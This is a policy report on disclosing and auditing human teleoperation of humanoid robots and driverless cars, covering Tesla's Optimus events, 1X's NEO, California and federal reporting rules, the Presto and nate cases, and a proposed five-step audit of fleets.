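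Someone in the home or factory may notice a problem before the remote staff do, and may be able to fix it by hand. This can help when the robot is stuck behind a chair, but it is dangerous if the robot's arm could start moving again without warning. Before anyone reaches in, the robot needs a local stop button that the remote operator can't override.

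## Telling users and audiences who is acting

Someone living with a robot may behave differently if a stranger is watching through its cameras. An audience at a robot demonstration may be less impressed, or impressed for a different reason, if a pilot is moving the robot's arms. Neither can reliably tell by looking whether a person is involved, so both depend on what the company tells them.

Companies can handle telling people about a robot's human pilot in four ways. They can disclose the pilot openly, where and when people see the robot. They can disclose it in small print, in terms or a help page that few people open. They can stay silent and leave people to guess. Or they can falsely claim that nobody is in control, which can also bring legal penalties. What the company said at the time is what matters, because a later admission doesn't help people who have already bought the robot or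 let it into their bedroom.

### Optimus in Burbank and Miami

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks, posed for photos and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Remote operators were apparently controlling some of the robots, and Tesla did not advertise this, according to *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A voice from at least one robot did say, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous."

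Tesla therefore did not announce that evening that it was using human operators, though people standing near that robot got an honest answer. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that Tesla may have used operators because Elon Musk asked late for the robots to be included. Even so, Tesla could easily have put a sign on the bar saying that people were helping to operate the robots.

heise online's *We, Robots* argued that people must have been in control because the robots answered without delay, which no AI model could do. This is a poor test now that AI speech models can reply about as quickly as people. The voice and the body can also have different controllers, so a human voice doesn't prove that a human is moving the arms.

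The second incident was in Miami in December 2025, at a Tesla event called "Autonomy Visualized". A video posted on Reddit shows an Optimus robot handing out water bottles. It knocks some off a desk, raises both hands towards its head and falls backwards. Many viewers thought a pilot had pulled off a virtual-reality headset while the robot was still copying the pilot's arm movements.

A live pilot is probably the simplest explanation for the gesture, because it came straight after a mishap, but the video doesn't show one and at least two other explanations are possible. Tesla has trained its robots with workers wearing headsets, so the policy could have learned the gesture from a recording that ran a few seconds too long and included a pilot taking off the headset. The robot could also have raised its arms in a failed attempt to balance. Only Tesla's record of the control source during the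 gesture could show which explanation is right. Tesla did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

On this evidence, Miami is another case in which the audience was not told who was controlling the robot. If a pilot was in control, that omission would be close to a false statement, because Tesla had invited people to an event named for autonomy.

In October 2025 Musk confirmed that a clip of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated". He also told investors that nobody had controlled the robot that did kung fu with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports no evidence that anybody was in control on either occasion, but after Burbank such statements are harder to believe even if they are true. Customers can't yet check for themselves, because Musk now aims to start delivering Optimus to them in late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes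 Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

### Behind a laboratory demonstration

In Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, Yifan Xu Miller describes spending a year with the engineers of a robotics laboratory. For months, the laboratory's humanoid had failed to take the cap off a bottle. The whole team cheered when it succeeded late one night, with a hesitant, jittery movement that became one second of a demonstration video.

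The video left out the failed attempts. It also left out the engineers who had guided the robot's movements by hand, arranged the room around its limits, or done parts of the work for it. Repairs, which often took between several days and two weeks, were missing too.

Miller concludes that the autonomy in headlines is a performance and not a real feature, which is a stronger conclusion than the bottle video supports. Engineers help every machine during its development, and if nobody was controlling the arm during the successful attempt, the robot was autonomous in that attempt. But the video doesn't show how often the robot fails, so viewers can't tell whether it succeeds once in 200 attempts or 190 times.

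Miller also saw people help robots during performances. At a technology conference, a speaker asked his humanoid for a hug, and it hugged him while an operator with a headset controlled every movement from just out of the audience's view. In a robot race, four engineers worked around one humanoid on an obstacle course. Two held the frame that would catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. The camera operator kept all four out of the picture.

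Miller doesn't quote anyone claiming that these robots were autonomous, so both cases count as silence about who was acting. But a speaker who asks a robot aloud for a hug implies that it can hear the request and act on it. Such staging can mislead an audience as much as a false statement, and it is harder to challenge afterwards because there is no statement to quote.

Some of the omissions were unintentional. The engineers had come to see their work as too ordinary to mention, and one called it "just tinkering". A company that asks its engineers to report any *significant* help will therefore probably get an incomplete list. It would do better to ask them who touched the robot, who sent it commands and how many attempts they made.

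### Ten videos from six makers

Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) is the most recent attempt to count how often companies label their videos. On 28 October 2026, its researchers checked ten videos from six makers for a statement, on the video or the maker's own page, about whether the robot was acting by itself. The summary's phrase "ten makers' videos" is easy to misread as ten makers.

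| Maker | Videos | Autonomy label |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 3 | Autonomous |
| AgiBot | 1 | Partly labelled |
| Boston Dynamics | 3 | None |
| Unitree | 1 | None |
| UBTECH | 1 | None |
| 1X | 1 | Not checked |

All three videos with a clear statement of autonomy come from Figure, so "three in ten" mostly reflects one company's habit. Of the six makers, one made a clear statement, one labelled part of its video, and three said nothing. The sixth, 1X, remains unchecked because its video had no captions for the researchers to read. The reviewer Marques Brownlee said in 2025 that 1X had labelled two scenes as autonomous, one of its robot answering the door and one of it putting away dishes. If he meant the same video, it belongs with AgiBot's in the partly labelled group.

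The sample can't give a rate for the industry. Token Runner presents these as the makers' most-watched videos, but only four of the ten had more than a million views on YouTube. Labelling also varies within a company. Unitree labelled one post "Fully Autonomous" in September 2026 but put no label on its H2-X robot launch in October, which had 14.7 million impressions on the social network X.

The researchers recorded what companies said, not what the robots did, so an unlabelled video may well show an autonomous robot. The count does support the narrower conclusion that large makers often publish popular videos without saying who is in control, and that none of the videos checked marked when a person was controlling the robot.

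Viewers can learn little about a robot's reliability from an "autonomous" label, even a true one. Figure reports that its newest policy succeeded in 56% of attempts in 30 homes it had never been in, up from 9% without pretraining on human video. Figure ends any attempt in which a person has to step in for safety and counts it as a failure, which is the right rule for measuring unaided success. But a company with that success rate could fill a video with successful attempts and truthfully label each one autonomous.

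### How many NEOs are in homes

NEO, a 30-kilogram home humanoid from 1X, a company founded in Norway, went on sale in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. For chores NEO can't do, 1X offers Expert Mode. The owner chooses a chore and a time in an app, and a 1X employee then operates the robot remotely to do the chore.

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in their launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, that the first deliveries to homes would come in 2026, mainly in the United States. There is little sign that customers had received any robots by early November of that year. The Russian magazine Computerra announced in late October that humanoids had arrived in apartments, but it gave no number of deliveries, and its main account of NEO at work came from a test a year earlier.

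Nine days later, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming". He reported that some 1X employees were using spare NEO heads to control devices at home, and that the full robots were due to reach homes by the end of the year. 1X had opened a factory in Hayward, California, with a target of 10,000 robots in its first year. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, those robots were going to internal testing, including a home-testing programme, before any customer deliveries. Customers therefore probably had very few or no NEOs in their homes at the start of November.

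### How much NEO does alone

1X has described NEO's autonomy in ways that are hard to reconcile. According to its *NEO* product page, the robot "works autonomously by default" and an Expert guides it through chores it doesn't know. But 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that human operators would do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reported. The day after the launch, he wrote on X that the company hoped to ship "a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026".

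In the launch statement, Jang and colleagues listed folding laundry among the chores that NEO takes on at the press of a button or a spoken command. The product page, however, gives laundry as an example of a chore for a scheduled Expert. A customer who wants NEO for laundry therefore can't tell whether the robot or an Expert will be doing it.

1X said that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day, but OODAloop noted in 2026 that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. In January 2026, 1X reported that a new model let NEO iron a shirt and open a sliding door without any examples of those tasks in its training data. This is an advance if it holds up, but a video of a task shows only that the robot can do it at least once, not that it can do it every week in a customer's home.

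In the best-known outside test of 1X's NEO, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot. It put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge. An operator with a headset controlled it throughout these tasks, so they did not test its autonomy. 1X was open about the teleoperation, and the operator told Stern, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building."

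A single autonomy percentage would not help buyers much. Suppose a NEO is switched on for 12 hours a day, or 84 hours a week. It waits, charges, answers questions and opens the door by itself, while an Expert does all the laundry and dishes in three two-hour sessions each week. The robot is autonomous for 78 of the 84 hours, or 93% of the time, although a person does every chore the owner bought it for.

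At its current prices, 1X probably can't rely on operators this heavily for long. If 10,000 robots each used an Expert for an hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A $499 monthly subscription would bring in less than $17 for each hour of help, and 1X would also have to pay for the robot out of that. It could reduce the cost by hiring where wages are lower or by limiting the sessions, and buyers would want to know about either.

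### What an operator can see and keep

NEO has two wide-angle cameras and four microphones. During an Expert session, 1X employees can see the home and the people in it through the cameras. Børnich said the first buyers would have to accept this. According to The Jerusalem Post, his reason was that 1X can't improve NEO without its customers' data.

1X has promised that nobody can take control without the owner's approval, that the owner sets the time, and that the software can blur people so that the operator can't see them. The owner can also mark no-go zones, which The Robot Report describes as places where the robot will never go. These protections are useful, but a no-go zone limits where the robot walks, not necessarily what its cameras show. Unless the software also masks the image, a wide-angle camera in the hall can show a bedroom through an open door. Blurring people also leaves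 letters on the table and the label on a medicine bottle readable.

The Wall Street Journal reported that videos of teleoperated chores become training data, so 1X records at least some of what operators do. Owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO, according to a company statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. It isn't clear whether opting out stops the recording or only its use in training. It is also unclear whether an Expert can hear the room, whereas Weave promises to collect no audio through Isaac 0.

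The documents customers accepted when pre-ordering don't answer these questions. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) required them to consent to the company's privacy policy. But 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated the day before the launch, covers matters such as contact details, payments and web browsing, and doesn't mention the robot's cameras, its microphones or Expert sessions. The terms also describe all product information on the website as "no more than a general illustration" that creates no warranty.

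1X openly disclosed the most important fact, that an employee may operate the robot in the customer's home, but the small print did not cover what happens to the recordings. The company may put this in its terms of sale, which customers see only when 1X invites them to complete the purchase. They can cancel within 14 days of that invitation and get the $200 deposit back.

All of these protections depend on the owner, but a guest, a cleaner or a teenager in the home may not know that a session is scheduled. 1X also advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with an app and a headset. An owner could use this to check on a pet or to watch a partner. Børnich has acknowledged that there is always some risk of a security breach, which could let an outsider watch the home.

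### How people respond to a hidden pilot

Robotics researchers sometimes run "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which participants believe a robot is acting by itself while a hidden researcher controls it. This lets researchers study how people would react to a robot that nobody can build yet.

People can trust a robot too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues used a robot controlled by a hidden researcher to guide each participant to a room. They then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. No comparison group knew about the researcher, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure would have made people more careful or reassured them.

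The evidence on what people reveal is more direct. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had an on-screen animated character interview people about themselves. They told some participants that a computer was running the character and others that a person was. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid to disclose personal information and showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

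An interview on a screen is very different from a robot that folds clothes. Still, if people reveal more when they think no person is present, a company that hides its operators will probably see things that residents would have kept private. The effect could be larger at home than in an interview, because people may forget the robot is there.

Beliefs about autonomy also affect blame. Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found in *Who Should I Blame?* (2006) that people gave a more autonomous robot more of both the credit and the blame, and gave less to themselves and to the other people involved. They didn't test a hidden operator, but their result suggests that if a remotely operated robot broke a vase, residents who thought it was autonomous would tend to blame the robot, when the fault might lie with a tired operator or a slow connection. Miller makes a similar argument about accountability,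 based on observation rather than an experiment.

Audiences may also read too much into a robot's shape. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer could. That is an expert's opinion, not a measured effect. If he is right, viewers will overestimate the robot even when its dance is accurately labeled "autonomous", unless the maker also tells them what it can't do.

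### The case for using pilots openly

Doing a chore through a teleoperated humanoid is difficult engineering, not a trick. A pilot working through NEO controls two arms and two hands, each hand with 22 degrees of freedom, over a video feed with some delay, while the robot keeps its balance. Miller notes that the operators behind conference demonstrations needed intensive training and got no credit for it. A company that names its pilots can take credit for both their skill and the robot that lets them use it.

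Using human pilots is also a normal stage of robot development. The magazine Computerra argues that homes vary too much for simulators to cover well, since a sock may have fallen under the sofa or somebody may have moved the cups. It calls selling a robot with a person behind it the most honest route to a real home robot, because 1X doesn't hide its operators. The chief executive of Zeroth, another robot company, has said that teleoperation in the home will be necessary for safety.

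These are good reasons to use a pilot, but they don't justify failing to disclose it. When Brownlee said that the chores in the Journal's test were teleoperated, for example, Børnich didn't dispute it. He replied that every action marked as AI in 1X's launch video was fully autonomous, and that the company had chosen not to promise anything that didn't already work. He distinguished teleoperated scenes from autonomous ones, which most of the companies in the October 2026 count didn't do.

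Modern robots need more precise labels than "autonomous" and "teleoperated". A pilot may choose where the hands go while a policy keeps the robot upright, or a person may approve a plan that the robot carries out alone. A more precise label can still fit in a caption, such as "A person moves the hands; the robot balances itself."

### A label that people could use

A buyer wants to know whether the robot will do a particular chore, so a useful label has to cover each task separately. For each task, it also has to give the share of working time that a person spends in control. Counting idle time would make that share look smaller. For a resident deciding whether to allow a session, the label has to state who can see and hear the home and how long the company keeps the recordings. A guest who hasn't read the label needs a signal on the robot itself.

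The label should also give a date and software version, because an update can change all the figures. For a demonstration video, it should include the number of attempts. "Autonomous, first success after months of failed attempts" would have described the bottle video fairly, and few viewers would have mistaken it for a finished product.

| Part of the label | What 1X has disclosed about NEO | What is missing |
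|---|---|---|
| Task | Doors, fetching and lights from the first day; laundry as an example for an Expert | A full list of chores, with unaided success rates |
| Share of time | "Autonomously by default" | Any figure for any chore |
| Who can see | A 1X employee with the owner's approval; the owner by app | The employee's location, access to sound, who reviews recordings and how long 1X keeps them |
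| Live signal | A lit ring during a session | A signal that means only this, and covers everyone who can watch |

1X's disclosure for NEO is strongest on who can see through the robot's cameras and weakest on how much of the time a human controls it. 1X could easily measure that share during its home testing, because its system detects when an Expert is connected. For the Journal's test, a two-line label would be enough: "A 1X operator in another room used the robot's cameras to control it throughout the dishes, table, sweater and water tasks."

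NEO's live signal for teleoperation is close to adequate. Computerra reports that a glowing ring on the robot's head shows when a teleoperation session is active. But 1X says the robot's "Emotive Ear Rings" show its battery, attention and other states. A guest who sees a ring light up can't be expected to know whether the robot is listening, low on power or controlled by a stranger.

Home security companies have dealt with a similar problem. According to SimpliSafe's *How is my Privacy Being Protected When Using Intruder Intervention?*, the light on a SimpliSafe camera blinks amber instead of blue whenever a company agent is watching live during an alarm. The company records everything the agent streams and adds it to a timeline the customer can check. If nobody cancels the alarm, the agent's access ends after 20 minutes.

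A home robot needs somewhat more, because a person can watch through it without moving it. One light could show that someone outside the home is receiving video or sound, and a second could show that someone is controlling the robot's movements. Both should work the same way for the owner's remote sessions as for employees' sessions. The robot should switch them on automatically whenever it sends a live stream or accepts remote commands, so that neither an operator nor an intruder with a stolen password can turn them off. A printed word such as "WATCHED" beside the first light would save guests from learning a colour code.

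## Giving regulators figures they can check

A figure such as "95% autonomous" means little unless somebody outside the company can find out how the company counted. Suppose a firm's robots attempt 1,000 half-hour jobs in a month. In 700 of them, the robot finishes with no help. In 200 a remote worker gives advice, in 60 a pilot takes over for a minute, and in 30 somebody on site frees the robot by hand, and the robot finishes all of these jobs too. It fails at the other 10 before anyone can help. The company could publish any of these figures:

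| Claim | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time without a pilot in control | 99.8% | Advice, help by hand, failures |
| Jobs completed | 99% | All human help |
| Jobs without a remote takeover | 94% | Advice, help by hand, failures |
| Jobs completed with no help | 70% | How much help the other jobs needed |

All four figures are true. If the company didn't count advice as help, its unaided success rate would rise from 70% to 90%, and it could justify this by pointing out that the robot controlled its own movements throughout. A good reporting rule makes a company state who was acting, how often and with what result, and defines those terms so that companies can't choose the most flattering count. Rules for driverless cars come closest to this.

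### California's replacement for disengagement reports

Companies testing driverless cars in California used to file an annual count of disengagements, the times when the automation switched off because it had failed or because a person had to take over for safety. Companies with a deployment permit, which lets them charge passengers, never had to report disengagements for their deployed cars, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo, which has such a permit, drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so the reports left out a lot of driving.

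California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped disengagement reports in rules finalized on 28 April 2026. The reports had included precautionary and routine interventions, and the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) concludes that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Besides crash reports, companies now file four other types of report, most of them monthly.

| Report | What triggers it | What it shows about human help |
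|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a fault keeps the car from driving reliably | Takeovers that the company attributes to a fault |
| Immobilization | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane and needs retrieval or a human driver | Who moved the car, and after how many minutes |
| Hard braking (testing only) | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second under heavy braking on a faster road | Nothing |
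| Miles travelled | Driving in autonomous mode | Nothing directly, but it turns counts into rates |

The immobilization report is a clear improvement because the DMV used to learn of stuck cars from social media and the news. Companies now have to report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether a remote driver, a first responder or a tow truck moved it. The mileage report is also an improvement. SFCTA (2025) had objected that an earlier draft required no mileage from deployed fleets, and without mileage nobody can tell whether 50 incidents are many or few.

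The reports still leave out some human help. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat. If a remote driver brakes a moving driverless car just before it makes a mistake, no test driver has taken over and the car isn't stuck, so the event fits neither the system-failure report nor the immobilization report.

It is also unclear whether a stop counts as an immobilization when remote advice gets the car moving again. The definition requires retrieval or a human driver, but the reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a car got moving again. Suppose a fleet has 100 stops in traffic lanes. Advice gets 90 cars moving, a remote driver moves eight, and a tow truck removes two. A company that follows the definition would report 10 immobilizations, while one that follows the form might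 report 100. The DMV could settle this with one sentence of guidance, and should do so before anyone compares companies.

Hard braking has a much more precise definition. A report is due if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Two engineers with the same log should get the same count. Rules for robot arms could define a takeover just as precisely, for example as any period in which a person's movement commands reached the motors.

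### What California asks about remote staff

California now has separate requirements for the two main remote jobs. A remote driver does at least part of the driving in real time, and a remote assistant gives the car advice or new goals. A remote driver needs an individual permit and a good driving record, while an assistant needs a valid driver's licence and training for each type of request. The draft rules also required permits for assistants, and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported that provision. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same standards to the remote staff of deployed fleets.

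An applicant for a driverless permit must also describe what triggers a request for help and how quickly staff respond, and give the average and maximum delay on the connection. Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey no figures for this delay, but they would have to report them to the DMV to run driverless cars in California. Companies may redact confidential business information from the version the public can request, so the figures may never become public.

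The monthly reports don't include the number of requests for remote assistance, so California has very little information about how much the assistants do, though it collects a lot about who they are. It also relies heavily on companies' assurances. For example, a company must certify that its staff answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. SFMTA had asked the DMV to collect regular data on whether companies meet that standard.

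If a company's figures are wrong, the DMV can demand sensor data and suspend the company's deployment permit for giving incorrect or misleading information. It can also impose milder penalties, such as a smaller fleet or shorter hours, whereas under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of a crash but stopped it before the part where the car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, which gives the DMV some evidence that doesn't come from the company.

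### The federal crash order and Markey's letter

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company has five days to report a crash involving a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. It reports less serious crashes monthly. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

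The 30-second window prevents a company from attributing a crash to a person when its system handed over control two seconds before impact. Rules for robots should have a similar window, so that a vase broken just after a pilot takes over still counts as an incident involving the learned policy.

The order covers only crashes, however. The Waymo in Austin that passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer hit nobody, so the order did not require a report. NHTSA also warns that the crash totals in some of its charts exceed the actual number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash with different details.

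On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance after all seven companies he had questioned refused to tell him how often their staff intervene. NHTSA can compel an answer, which a senator's letter can't, because the statute behind the crash order lets the agency require anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. It could therefore ask the seven companies for the number of interventions without waiting for a new law.

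California finalized its rules four weeks after the letter, although it had been drafting them since 2024. The rules address Markey's questions about staff qualifications and connection delay, but not his question about frequency.

### Other countries, and robots outside traffic

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a useful definition of autonomy. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A car with a remote person ready to brake therefore doesn't qualify, even if that person never touches the controls. The Act also creates an offence of marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

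Germany, like California, distinguishes remote driving from remote supervision, with separate rules for people who drive from a distance and for "technical supervisors", who can approve a manoeuvre or switch off a self-driving car. A company must decide in advance which kind of help it provides, which makes it harder to describe a driver as an adviser later.

None of this applies to a humanoid in a kitchen. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is mainly about safety. Its record-keeping duties concern safety software and safety-related decisions, so a company could meet them without recording whether a person or the robot's software performed a task. Safety standards for humanoids likewise deal with hazards such as falls and collisions, and a robot can be equally safe with or without a remote operator.

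The EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty exists so that people don't mistake a machine for a person, and it doesn't require a company to disclose that a person is operating a robot. A notice that reads "This robot uses AI" could satisfy the Act and still leave a family unaware that an employee is washing their dishes by remote control.

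Other EU laws partly fill this gap. Consumer law prohibits misleading commercial claims, and data-protection law requires a company to tell people why it collects their personal data and who receives it. These laws can apply when a hidden pilot watches through a robot's cameras, but they don't require the company to report how often that happens. Adding "or by a person at a distance" to the AI Act's notice would cover disclosure to users, but a separate rule would still be needed to make companies report to regulators how much human help their robots receive.

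### Presto and nate

In two American cases, companies sold human work as automation. Neither case involved a robot, but both companies relied on remote workers whom investors didn't know about.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. Between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed in five filings that the system eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that restaurants achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff and excluded those by Presto's off-site workers, who were mainly in the Philippines and India.

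The first version of Presto's own technology turned speech into text, and a worker then entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders. Presto's formula left out this work and counted only the orders in which restaurant staff stepped in. If staff stepped in on 50 of 1,000 orders in the first version, the formula would give 95%, although the system had completed none of the orders alone. Presto later disclosed an average of 85% across restaurants using its technology, so the 95% figure was too high even by its own measure.

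Presto's executives knew about the problem. In January 2023 one of them objected that the company was advertising 95% accuracy to investors when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

The second case concerns nate, a shopping app that promised to let customers "skip the checkout", as Fortune (2025) reported. When a customer tapped "buy" on an item online, AI was supposed to complete the purchase. According to the US Department of Justice, the actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Prosecutors allege that nate's founder, Albert Saniger, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate and told employees that the figures were a trade secret.

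| | Presto | nate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No human order taking, over 95% "non-intervention" | AI completes purchases |
| Actual automation | None in the first version, about 30% of orders in the later one | Effectively zero, according to prosecutors |
| Legal ground | Misleading statements in selling securities, inaccurate reports, no proper disclosure controls | Securities fraud and wire fraud |
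| Outcome | Order to stop violating the law, January 2025, with no fine | Founder charged, April 2025 |

Presto neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and the SEC took the company's poor finances and cooperation into account. By then Presto had sold its assets to a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital, which put in $18 million (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*). The business kept its staff and customers under a new name. The charges against Saniger are more serious because fraud requires intent, while the SEC needed to show only negligence for its main charge against Presto.

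### Why the law reaches investors first

Both cases concern investors' money. Presto's main violation was breaking a law against misleading statements in the offer or sale of securities. Its claims were in dated filings that anybody could compare with its internal messages, and the law required those filings to be accurate. A robot company that makes the same claim in a video for customers may leave much less evidence, and no agency routinely collects such videos.

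Harm to investors is also easier to show than harm to customers. Investors paid for a technology company and got one that needed a call centre. Drive-through customers still got their burgers, and nate's shoppers generally received what they had ordered. If a pilot folds somebody's laundry while the owner thinks a policy is doing it, the laundry still gets folded, but the owner loses privacy and the chance to refuse, which are hard to price.

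Consumer law can deal with some of this. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive claim that affects a customer's decision, and a customer who paid $20,000 for a robot sold as autonomous would have a good argument. But someone has to discover first that a person is operating the robot. Investors have lawyers and analysts who examine a company before buying its shares, yet an analyst who covered Presto didn't learn how much its system relied on people until November 2023. A household is much less likely to find out, which is a good reason to require regular reports instead of waiting for complaints.

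### Confidentiality and the penalty for caution

Companies have reasonable objections to detailed reporting. A list of everything that makes a robot ask for help would show competitors where the robot's policy is weak, and staffing figures would reveal the company's costs. Reporting also takes work. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, complained that California's new reports were extensive, had short deadlines and offered unclear safety benefits. It asked that companies have at least until the end of the following month to file each report. The final testing rules allow about that long for the hard-braking report, but only until around the middle of that month for the other three.

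These objections justify keeping some details confidential, but not the total number of interventions. Competitors could learn little from the fact that people helped with 290 of 1,000 jobs. The nate case also shows why a regulator shouldn't accept a claim that a figure is a trade secret without seeing the figure.

NHTSA's crash reporting order is a good model because it specifies in advance the only three items that companies may ask to keep confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative. For robots, a regulator could publish the totals for each type of human help and keep the raw logs and detailed causes confidential. Video from homes needs stronger protection because it reveals residents' private lives as well as business information.

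The other objection is that raw intervention rates make cautious companies look worse. Suppose one company tells its operators to step in whenever they are unsure. They intervene 50 times in 100,000 miles, and the cars have no crashes. A rival tells its operators to wait, and has 10 interventions and two crashes over the same distance. A ranking by interventions alone would put the rival first and encourage the cautious company to wait longer. California dropped disengagement reports partly for this reason.

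But removing precautionary interventions from the count gives companies an incentive to classify takeovers as precautionary rather than as the result of a fault, and companies make that judgement first. Regulators would do better to collect every intervention with its reason, publish the counts alongside the outcomes, and set no limit on the raw intervention rate. An auditor could then check whether the reasons match the logs.

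### An audit in five steps

The audit below would suit a fleet of robot arms or humanoids and needs no new technology.

1. **Agree on the definitions before counting starts.** The company and the regulator write down what counts as a job, a success, advice, a takeover and help by hand. Each job then gets one result and a list of every kind of help it received. The company can still advertise whichever figure it likes, but it has to publish the unaided success rate next to it.

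2. **Lock the logs.** At the end of each day, the company sends the regulator a hash of its logs, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one entry later would produce a different code. The regulator doesn't have to store any video, and the company can't quietly edit a log after learning that an auditor wants it. A hash can't reveal help that the company never logged, so the other steps are still necessary.

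3. **Check a random sample.** The auditor chooses the jobs, mostly from those that the company reported as unaided, because that is where missing help would be. Suppose the company reports 9,500 unaided successes in 10,000 jobs. The auditor examines 300 of them and finds help in 12, or 4%. The best estimate is then that about 380 of the 9,500 had help, which lowers the unaided success rate from 95% to about 91%. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 93%, so the company's figure is too high even allowing for chance.

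4. **Compare the logs with staffing and connection records.** Suppose the company reports that 2% of the 10,000 jobs needed help, for 30 seconds each. That is 100 minutes of work. If its payroll shows 480 hours of remote staff time in the same period, the auditor should ask what these people were doing. They may have been waiting for calls or making training data, so the gap is not proof of hidden help. Records of who connected to which robot, and when, can usually settle the question. The auditor should include contractors, since Presto's and nate's workers were mostly overseas, and ask site staff about help by hand.

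5. **Turn up unannounced and cut the remote link.** The auditor picks a site and a robot on the day, so the company can't prepare its best machine or choose easy work. The robot then does its normal jobs without a connection to any person, and the auditor checks any link to a remote computer that runs the policy. Suppose the company claims 95% unaided success and the robot completes 30 of 40 ordinary jobs. If the claim were true, a result this bad would happen by chance about once in 50,000 such tests.

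The last step is safe for a robot that folds clothes on a table or works inside a fence, but with a car in traffic or a humanoid carrying a hot pan, losing the link could hurt someone. In those cases the auditor can leave the link open and record everything that passes through it, or repeat the job in a closed test area. A less drastic option is to block movement commands and advice but let a person on site and the remote staff stop the robot. Each stop counts as a failure, as in other tests of unaided success, but the auditor should report the stops separately.

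A startup with ten robots can't afford the same audit as a company with 10,000. The regulator could limit the startup's audit to definitions, locked logs and one unannounced visit a year, then take larger samples as the fleet grows. It should also repeat the visit after a major software update.
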